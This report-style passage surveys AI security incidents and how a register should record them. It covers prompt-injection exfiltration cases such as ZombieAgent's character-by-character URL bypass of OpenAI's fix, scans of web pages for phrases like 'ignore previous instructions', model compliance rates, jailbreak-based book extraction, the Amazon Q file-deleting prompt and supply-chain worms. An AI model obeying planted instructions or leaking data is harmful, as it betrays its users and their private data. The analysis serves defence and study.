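| Case | Product | Where the instructions came from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeminiJack | Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search | A shared document, calendar invitation or email | Demonstration; fixed |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT's Deep Research agent | An email | Demonstration; fixed August 2025 |
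| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT connected to outside accounts | An email | Demonstration; fixed December 2025, published January 2026 |
| Calendar leak | Google's Gemini | A calendar invitation | Demonstration; fixed, published January 2026 |
| Reprompt | Microsoft's Copilot, but not the enterprise version | A link | Demonstration; fixed, published January 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Other people's AI agents | Alibaba Cloud itself | Real use, reported December 2026 |

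GeminiJack closely resembles EchoLeak. The security company Noma found it in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Gemini Enterprise searches a company's mail, calendars and documents, and an outsider could plant instructions in any of them. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* says that an employee's routine search set off the attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says only that attackers *could* have exploited the flaw.

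The ZombieAgent attack got around a restriction that OpenAI had introduced in response to an earlier attack, ShadowLeak. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent find private data in the user's inbox, add it to a web address, and open that address. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how a researcher at the security company Radware bypassed this restriction. The new email supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. The restriction did not apply because ChatGPT altered none of them. OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, and the researcher reported ZombieAgent in September.

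The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a meeting invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the day's schedule, Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it. Under many companies' settings, the attacker could read the new event. Because the leak didn't need a web address, a defence that watched only for suspicious web requests would have missed it.

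Reprompt is harder to classify. Microsoft let a link to Copilot include a question, which Copilot ran as though the user had typed it, and researchers at the security company Varonis put their own instructions there. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), a single click was enough, and the attacker's server then kept sending Copilot further instructions. The record should call this indirect injection because an outsider wrote the instructions and the user was the victim, even though the first instructions arrived through the user's own input box, as in direct injection. It should also note that a link delivered them.

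Browser agents and coding assistants are exposed in the same way because both read text written by strangers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These attacks were demonstrations, as was HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw. The tampered extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, did reach the public, but that was a supply-chain attack because the attacker changed the software itself.

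The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as part of its anti-abuse measures and says it will stop. The editor of a register should record the case as indirect injection in the wild, with the company as the source. To add a breach of confidentiality, the editor would need evidence that an agent sent back some of the requested information.

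Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were also developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This is a good reason to expect incidents, though developing such tools does not itself count as an incident.

### Injected instructions on live web pages

The public web is one of the few places where outsiders can look for injections systematically. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, then removed tutorials and news stories about prompt injection from the matches. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected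 machines, for a total of 15,387.

How many of these were harmful depends on what counts as harm. The researchers gave each injection one or more labels for its purpose.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| of which: running destructive commands | 157 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
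| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website, job candidate or review | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

At most 170 of the injections, or 1.1%, tried to steal data or run a destructive command. Adding the self-promoters raises the share to as much as 11%. The researchers also class disruption as offensive, and on that basis between 58% and 68% of the injections were attacks. But many of the disruptive ones are just instructions for a visiting program to output random numbers. A website owner tired of automated copying might add such a line in self-defence, and site operators placed about four-fifths of the injections found in Common Crawl. Anyone who quotes a figure for "malicious" injections should therefore say which purposes it includes.

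Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers mostly found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search results, and efforts to keep AI agents away. They found a small number of attempts to steal data, and the one they described was a website author's experiment. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025. The number of cases in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the counts.

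Both scans probably missed many injections. They searched for known phrases, so they would have missed an email-style request like EchoLeak's, which never mentions AI. A website can also use cloaking to show its injection only to AI agents. More importantly, neither scan covered private email, calendars or shared documents, which carried the instructions in most of the demonstrations above.

### How often models comply

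An injection on a page does no harm unless a model follows it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the raw response of the web server, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to check whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

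| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | No usable answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 195 | 57 |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 284 | 414 |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 144 | 166 |
| Closed models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 31 | 201 |

Models followed 3.9% of the injections when the page was in plain text but only 1.1% when it was in HTML, the code in which web pages are written. In HTML, the model can see that a sentence has been hidden from human readers, while in plain text the sentence looks like any other. The raw responses had the lowest rate, 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Failed runs are not evidence that a model resisted an injection, and leaving them out raises the rate for small models from 4.2% to 5.0%.

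In six runs, the model flagged the injected instructions but followed them anyway. A product that relies on the model to report attacks would therefore have shown a warning and still done what the attacker wanted.

These rates describe models without the tools or safeguards of a finished agent. They could be too high for a product that filters its inputs well. They could also be far too low for a determined attacker who tailors injections to a particular model, as Aim Security did with Copilot, because the test used only injections that people had left on web pages. AI companies publish their own resistance rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Two rates can be compared only if both are reported with the number of attempts, the defences switched on, and whether the attacker could learn from failures and try again.

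A low rate can still mean a high risk because attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The closed models followed 5 injections in 800 runs, so p is 0.00625. For an attacker who sends 100 emails:

1 − (1 − 0.00625)^100 = 1 − 0.534 = 0.466

The attacker has a 47% chance of at least one success. With 500 emails, the chance is 96%.

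The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts seldom are. If an attacker sends the same email to the same product 100 times, and the product resists it for a reason that does not change, the later attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success. An attacker who rewrites the email after each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Even a successful attempt causes little damage if the model has no private data or no way to send it out.

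Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", makes the same argument about filters. He considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks almost worthless in security, because the attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success. This is persuasive for a targeted attack on valuable data but too harsh as a general rule, because a filter also slows attacks and leaves failed attempts that defenders can notice.

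### Can anyone fix it?

David C thinks that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He compares an LLM to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what it can then do. One simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, so that an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the company's files. If the remaining risk is too high, an LLM may be unsuitable.

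Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem you "solve" before moving on.

Ravia, writing some months before the NCSC's post, was more hopeful. He argued that "prompt injection" is too broad a category to defend against and proposed a narrower one, the *LLM scope violation*, in which outside text makes a model use private data from inside. He compared this to the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Once programmers had named it, they developed a specific defence that stopped most attacks. The comparison is weak in one respect, because that defence checks whether a known value in memory has changed, which a computer can do exactly, and there is no equally exact check for whether a sentence will act as an instruction. Aim Security also sold protection based on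 this research.

Reddy and Gujral think that strictly separating outside content from inside content could have blocked EchoLeak, and they suggest two ways to do it. The weaker method is to tag outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. This makes an attack harder, as David C accepts, but it still relies on the model to ignore those instructions. The stronger method is to keep strangers' emails out of any answer about internal projects. This would have stopped EchoLeak even if the model followed every instruction it read, but it makes the assistant less useful, because employees sometimes need information from a stranger's email. The paper describes its comparison of these defences as theoretical, although the paragraph that discusses it also mentions "our tests".

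Much of the disagreement is about what people want to fix. A company can fix a product against a given kind of leak by removing the model's access to private data, to untrusted text or to a way of sending data out. Nobody has shown how to fix the model so that it reliably ignores planted instructions while still reading the text around them. The repairs described above fit this pattern. OpenAI closed the route ShadowLeak used to send data out, and a researcher soon found another. The claim that nobody will ever fix the model is a prediction, and David C describes it as a "good chance" rather than a certainty. A register should therefore write "fixed" only next to a particular route and date.

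### What a record needs

An entry for a prompt injection should cover four things that a general incident form can easily miss.

| What to record | Why it matters | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| The untrusted content: who wrote it, where it was, and how the model came to read it | Separates indirect injection from a jailbreak, and helps find other copies | An outsider's email, which Copilot's search retrieved |
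| The permissions the model held | Sets the upper limit on the damage | Could read the employee's mail, files and chats; could not send email |
| The action the model took | Shows whether it only read the instruction or also obeyed | Put data into an image address, in the researchers' tests |
| The logs: which exist, who holds them, and who has checked them | Supports or undermines any claim about victims | Microsoft reported no known exploitation |

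The text of an injection is important evidence, but a public register should describe it rather than print it, because the same text may also work against other products. The editor can keep a private copy of the original. The entry for a jailbreak should include the rule the user bypassed and what the user did with the answer.

Logs are often the weakest part of the record. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which may mean recording the model's full inputs and outputs and every tool call. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. Even a careful victim may not have the right logs. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the request that carried the data, so the victim's browser and office network might have recorded nothing. In Reprompt, the later instructions came from the attacker's server, so the opening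 prompt did not reveal what the attacker took.

A statement that "no customers were affected" should come with the name of whoever checked, the logs they used and the period those logs cover. If the company does not give these details, the entry should read "no known exploitation; basis not stated".

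## Compromised models, packages and serving software

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they install or depend on, such as a software package or a model file. AI developers write only a small part of their products themselves, which gives attackers many outside components to target.

| Component | What it is | How an attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a trained model uses | Uploads a model file that runs code when someone loads it |
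| Datasets | Examples for training or testing | Adds corrupted examples, or a loading script that runs code |
| Libraries | Ready-made code that developers install as packages | Publishes a malicious version from a stolen account, or a new package with a plausible name |
| Serving software | Programs that run models across many machines | Sends commands to a control interface left open to the internet |
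| Connectors | Links from a model to mail, files or other services | Steals the access tokens they hold, or alters their code |
| Add-ons | Extra abilities for an agent or a code editor | Publishes a malicious add-on, or tampers with a popular one |

Corrupted examples are a form of poisoning. Most of the other routes let the attacker run code on someone's machine, often without involving the model.

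### Model files that run code

Developers often save models with *pickle*, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any function available to Python, including one that runs system commands. Python runs them while loading the file, so an attacker's code can run before anyone uses the model.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so a program that loads the file has no instructions to carry out. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights or against a separate script that comes with the model.

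Scans of public model hubs have produced very different totals. The 2024 study *Models Are Codes* checked more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700. In April 2025 the security company Protect AI reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. An issue may be only an unusual function call, so this total is a poor measure of how many attackers there were.

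JFrog, another security company, reviewed models that existing scanners had marked as unsafe and reported in 2025 that more than 96% of the alarms were false. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time. The figure doesn't measure how often harmless models set off alarms. Scanners can also miss attacks. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe.

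Maintainers of an incident register should record a scanner's alert as a lead to investigate. They should reclassify it as an attempted attack if an analyst confirms that the file is malicious, and as a breach only if there is evidence that a person or program loaded the file.

### ShadowRay

The disputed flaw in Ray, software that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines, was in the interface for submitting jobs. By default the interface required no password, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster.

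Researchers reported the vulnerability in Ray in 2023 along with four others. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed the other four but argued that Ray is meant to run its users' code and that its documentation told them to keep clusters inside a trusted network. The dispute is partly about whether to call this a vulnerability, since Ray worked as its designers intended but was dangerous on the open internet, where many owners had put their clusters.

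The flaw received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a "disputed" tag. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting it since September 2023, in a campaign Oligo named ShadowRay. The company found hundreds of compromised clusters. Attackers had used some to mine cryptocurrency, and some held passwords and access tokens for other services.

The dispute over the flaw in Ray made these attacks harder to track. It kept the flaw out of some security scans and left no repaired version to compare an installation with. A version check could not have identified the victims anyway, because the same copy of Ray is fairly safe on a private network but easy to attack on a public one. A record of this case needs a field for how the owner configured the software. It should also have separate fields for whether the maker accepts the flaw and whether anyone has exploited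 it.

Oligo reported a second campaign through the same weakness in November 2025, when it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. The count covers exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised. Ray has since added optional token authentication.

### The Amazon Q extension

The Amazon Q coding assistant is available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to insert code into the extension's public repository. The code contained a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped the code in version 1.84.0.

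Amazon withdrew the version and said a syntax error had kept the code from running and no customer had lost anything. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's weak security. The figure of nearly a million installations that news stories often cite covers every version of the extension.

The Amazon Q supply-chain attack was also a prompt injection, because the harmful part was text from an outsider, meant to make a model act against its user. The primary label should be supply-chain compromise, and the secondary label should be attempted indirect prompt injection. The prompt came inside the product, whereas EchoLeak's instructions arrived in an email, which a filter could at least scan. The entry should record a confirmed breach of the extension's integrity and no known damage to users.

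### LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used on their own code. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build process always installed the latest Trivy, so it ran a malicious version that stole credentials. According to the Linux news site LWN, these included those for one developer's PyPI account, which the attackers used to upload their versions directly. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the source code on GitHub remained clean.

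The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers' server. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch noticed it because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that nobody there had chosen to install LiteLLM that day. A plugin in the AI code editor Cursor had pulled it in.

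The first-hand accounts disagree about the scale of the attack.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The count for the shorter window comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* and is based on PyPI's download logs for 46 minutes. The count for the longer window comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI carried out the quarantine, so it is probably the better source for the duration. The two counts are equivalent to about 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, which suggests that the length of the window explains much of the difference. Anyone checking their own machines should use an even longer period, because LiteLLM's advice covers installations up to 16:00 UTC, about five hours after the first upload. Dholakia and Jaff (2026),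 in *Security Townhall Updates*, say the packages had been deleted by then.

None of these figures counts victims. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and FutureSearch says that installing the package was enough to trigger it. FutureSearch treats the 23,142 downloads of this version through the installer pip as 23,142 environments in which the malware ran, which is too confident because one build server can download the same package many times. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only when someone loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, so many of the 14,532 downloads of that version may not have triggered it.

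Developers who had pinned their version of LiteLLM were safe. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations fetched the latest version automatically. PyPI recommends using lock files, which list the exact version and fingerprint of every package, and waiting a few days before installing new releases.

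One company, Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI companies, is known to have been breached as a result. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the breach. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, but The Record reports that Mercor did not immediately answer questions about the claim. The OECD monitor's entry, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), combines the attack on LiteLLM with the breach at Mercor and describes "thousands of firms" as affected. Two linked records would be better, one for the malicious releases and one for Mercor, with the amount of stolen data marked as Lapsus$'s claim.

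### Mini Shai-Hulud

Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. It runs when a developer installs an infected package, steals the developer's credentials, and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintains. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket dates the start of the campaign to 29 April 2026 and suspects that a group called TeamPCP is behind it. One early target was PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, according to Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026).

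The best account of how the malware got into a project is the *Postmortem* (2026) from TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May, an attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automatic check ran the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it, and this left infected files in a cache that TanStack's release process also used. The attacker then withdrew the proposal. Nearly eight hours later, the maintainers accepted some unrelated changes, which started the release process and loaded the infected files. The malware took a temporary publishing token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

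FutureSearch had argued in March that PyPI's Trusted Publishers system would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. The system replaces stored passwords with temporary tokens that only a project's own release process can obtain. TanStack used npm's equivalent, but the attacker still got a token by taking over the release process. Such systems make a stolen password less useful, but a package released through the official process may still be malicious.

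The malicious change carried the author name "claude" and an invented address, but TanStack notes in its postmortem that this was not Anthropic's Claude. An editor who relied on the name could misfile the case as an attack by an AI agent. The postmortem's summary credits one outside researcher with detecting the malware, while its timeline credits another, so the record should name both.

The campaign infected many packages besides TanStack's. Walton (2026), in *Mini Shai Hulud*, counts more than 170 on npm and PyPI, including some from the AI company Mistral, while Semgrep reports more than 400. TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded its infected versions.

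Statements from victims are better evidence of harm. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data. OpenAI had been introducing settings that would have blocked the new package, but the two devices did not have them yet. Grafana Labs, another victim, hired the security firm Mandiant, which found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana delivers to users.

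The format of a vulnerability database doesn't always suit malicious packages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) gives the malware in TanStack's packages a CVE number and the weakness class "embedded malicious code". For one package, it lists every version from 1.167.68 up to, but not including, 1.167.72. That range covers four version numbers, but each package had only two malicious versions. Someone checking whether they installed malware needs the exact version numbers.

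### Miasma

According to Akamai (2026), the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared on GitHub on 12 May, so anyone could adapt it. On 1 June a similar worm called Miasma infected packages from the software company Red Hat. The attackers had taken over an employee's GitHub account, but Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026) reports that nobody knew how they had done it or whether they belonged to TeamPCP. A register should therefore link the two worms without attributing them to the same group.

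iTnews' *'Miasma' worm infests Red Hat npm packages* gives a total of 96 infected versions across 32 packages, which together had more than 115,000 downloads a week. This measures the packages' normal popularity, not downloads of the infected versions. Red Hat removed most of them within two hours. It said that they were for internal development only and that it had found no effect on customers. But the packages were on a public registry, and the malware ran during installation, so outside developers who installed them could still have lost credentials.

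The worm returned two days later, and Likhith (2026), in *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*, counted 57 affected packages and at least 286 malicious versions, including the official software kit of the voice-AI company Vapi. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a parallel attack on source repositories, in which the worm configured five developer tools to run it automatically. "Prompt injection" is the wrong label when a tool's settings start the malware, because no model has to read or obey an instruction.

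*Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub later disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. This is not a count of victims either, and GitHub may have disabled some repositories as a precaution. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) relays Microsoft's report of another wave on 24 June.

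Most of the packages these worms infected have little to do with AI. A register of AI incidents should have entries for the infected AI libraries, the AI companies that lost credentials and the attacks aimed at coding agents, and link those entries to a general record of each worm. Otherwise a single campaign against JavaScript developers could add hundreds of "AI incidents" to the register's total.

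### Malicious OpenClaw add-ons

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with *skills*, which are folders of instructions and sometimes code. In February 2026 the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public site for sharing them, and reported that 341 (12%) were malicious. Most of the malicious skills belonged to one campaign and told the user to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing malware. Unlike the one-click flaw, this attack didn't require a programming error in OpenClaw.

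The poisoned add-on in MITRE's case study was a test by the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, separate from the criminal campaign. He also inflated the add-on's download count to more than 4,000 to make it look popular. A register should record the test and the campaign as separate entries and should not use ClawHub's download counts to estimate the number of victims of either.

### Package names that models invent

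Coding models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices a name that models often invent can register it and upload malware, then wait for someone to follow a model's advice. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked every package the models recommended.

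| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendations that named a nonexistent package | 19.7% |
| Average for commercial models | At least 5.2% |
| Average for open models | 21.7% |
| Different invented names | 205,474 |

An attacker who registers an invented package name needs models to suggest that name again. When researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names appeared in all ten repetitions and 39% never reappeared. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones, especially coding agents that can check whether a package exists.

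The study measured the opportunity for attacks rather than actual attacks. In an earlier demonstration, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though some probably came from automated scanners and mirrors. To record a real case, an editor needs evidence that the package was malicious and evidence that a model suggested it, such as a saved conversation. Without evidence of the model's suggestion, the case is an ordinary malicious-package incident.

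### What to record

For a supply-chain attack, the main fields would look like this for LiteLLM.

| Field | LiteLLM entry |
|---|---|
| Component | LiteLLM's Python package on PyPI; not the official Docker image or the source code |
| Version | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| Hash | One for each malicious file, from PyPI or a preserved copy |
| Time available | From 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026; 40 minutes, 46 minutes or 2 hours 32 minutes, depending on the source |
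| Installations | Unknown; more than 119,000 downloads, according to PyPI |
| Execution | Confirmed on a machine at FutureSearch; total unknown |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. A company can use it to find copies of a malicious file in its caches after the registry has deleted the original. LiteLLM also published hashes of its clean releases, which help users confirm that an older copy is genuine. The record of a worm may need more than one hash. Researchers quoted by Help Net Security found that Miasma encrypted its code differently for each infection, so its record needs the hash of every known file.

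The execution field should state whether the evidence shows a download, an installation, execution or theft. A registry's log shows a download, and a build log or list of installed packages shows an installation. To show that the malware ran, an investigator needs traces such as a file it created or a connection to the attacker's server. Showing theft requires further evidence, such as a record of the data leaving or someone using a stolen password. A company that finds evidence only of installation should enter "installed, execution unknown" and replace its credentials anyway.

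## Exposed conversations, stolen access and copied models

A company that runs an AI service stores its users' conversations, sells access to a model, and usually keeps the model itself secret. A leaked conversation harms the user, stolen access leaves a paying customer with the bill, and a copied model takes away some of the advantage its developer had from building it.

### Conversations that strangers could read

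The best-known early leak from ChatGPT was caused by a software bug rather than an attack. On 20 March 2023, some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the bug to redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to fetch data from a cache, which stores recently used information for quick access. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection handled requests and answers in order. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it, even if it was for a different user. A change OpenAI made that morning sharply increased the number of cancellations.

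The fault may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. People sometimes misquote the 1.2% as a share of all users. OpenAI said only that a small percentage of users had been able to see the chat titles.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat messages and secret keys, and anyone who found it could run commands on it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. A register should list the exposure as confirmed, but note that it is unknown whether anyone else took the data. It should also give the count in log lines, because a million lines could represent far fewer conversations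 and even fewer people.

The third kind of leak began when users shared their own conversations. ChatGPT let people create a public link to a conversation and tick a box to make it discoverable. In July 2025, Fast Company found about 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some of them very personal, and OpenAI withdrew the option within days. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button published a page without warning users that search engines could list it. Neither case involved a break-in, so whether it counts as a breach of confidentiality depends on what users had agreed to. There is a good argument for calling the Grok case a breach, but a weaker one for ChatGPT, because its users had ticked a box, though many evidently misunderstood it.

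### When a model repeats its training data

All of these conversations leaked from a cache, a database or a web page, not from the model itself. A model can also reproduce text from its training data, especially passages that appeared there many times. The developer can then filter the output or retrain the model without the passage, since there is no exposed file to secure.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT could be made to reproduce text from its training data. An odd, repetitive request made the model drop its conversational style and produce unrelated text. The researchers compared this output with a very large collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, some containing real people's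 contact details. They told OpenAI about the flaw before publishing.

In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models on copyrighted books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of the first Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once jailbroken, reproduced some entire books almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after a small part. These results are strong evidence that widely copied published text can be extracted, but they don't show that one user can extract another user's private chat. That would require the developer to have trained on the chat and the model to have memorised it.

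Finding a secret in training data proves even less, because it shows only that a model could have seen the secret, not that any model has repeated it. The Hacker News' *12,000+ API Keys and Passwords Found in Public Datasets* (2025) reports that Truffle Security found nearly 12,000 passwords and keys that still worked in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, the public web archive. The same article reports that Microsoft's Copilot could reach material from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories that their owners had since made private. Copilot could do this because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had kept copies, although the result looks like memorisation.

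An investigator can call a leak memorisation only if the leaked passage exactly matches the training data and a log shows that it was not in the model's input. A phone number that looks real could be fabricated. EchoLeak does not meet the second condition, because the private data came from documents that Copilot had just retrieved.

### The Dragos test

A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. An application can send it to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards it to one of many inference providers (companies that run models for others), and the provider may pass it on again. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tried to find out who reads prompts along the way. Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts containing *canary tokens*, bait that alerts its owner when someone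 uses it.

Each prompt contained its own secret web links and login details. Some were working keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but they opened only empty accounts that recorded every action. Because each secret appeared in just one prompt, anyone who used it must have seen that prompt or a copy of part of it. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could match each attempt to use a secret to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

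The researchers also mapped the prompts' routes. They included the address of an image on their own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its location. They also sent slightly faulty requests, which returned error messages from companies further along the chain. They traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system they could not identify.

| Type of company | What Dragos observed | Best description |
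|---|---|---|
| Three hosting providers, unnamed | Strangers used AWS keys from the prompts, some within hours | Theft by intruders |
| Resellers on an open marketplace | They logged customers' requests; people opened the links and tried the passwords by hand | Misuse of access that the marketplace allowed |
| A router, unnamed | It sent some traffic to that marketplace without telling customers | Undisclosed forwarding; the operator says it has stopped |
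| A Chinese model developer, later named as MiniMax | Its systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models | Collection of data, often against the customer's privacy setting |

The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. The researchers had sent each key once, to one provider, during short periods in late October. The intruder took every request sent in those periods, including some the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived, which fits the pattern, but the provider has not confirmed it.

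In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts and responses. The provider may have stored them anyway, or the intruder may have copied the prompts in transit, which could happen even if the provider stored nothing. An entry should therefore record the setting and leave the cause open.

These three cases count as security incidents because the intruders and the providers were real, even though the prompts were a test. CodeWall's break-in at McKinsey doesn't count, since the intruder was the researchers' own agent. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled them alongside the test prompts. That is a reasonable inference, but Dragos couldn't confirm it because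 it could monitor only its own secrets.

### What the test can attribute

The canaries show reliably that someone read a prompt. To work out which company lost it, the researchers had to compare the routes prompts took, and for MiniMax the comparison is quite persuasive. *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that the links were opened only when a prompt reached MiniMax's own cloud, and never when other companies ran MiniMax's models. Atlas Cloud, a US company that had forwarded requests to MiniMax, investigated and reached the same conclusion, though it had an obvious interest in finding another company at fault.

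MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had not retained full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. It also found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that conversations had reached third parties. An automatic scanner would explain most of the activity, but Dragos saw links opened two to three days after it sent them, which is slow for a security check.

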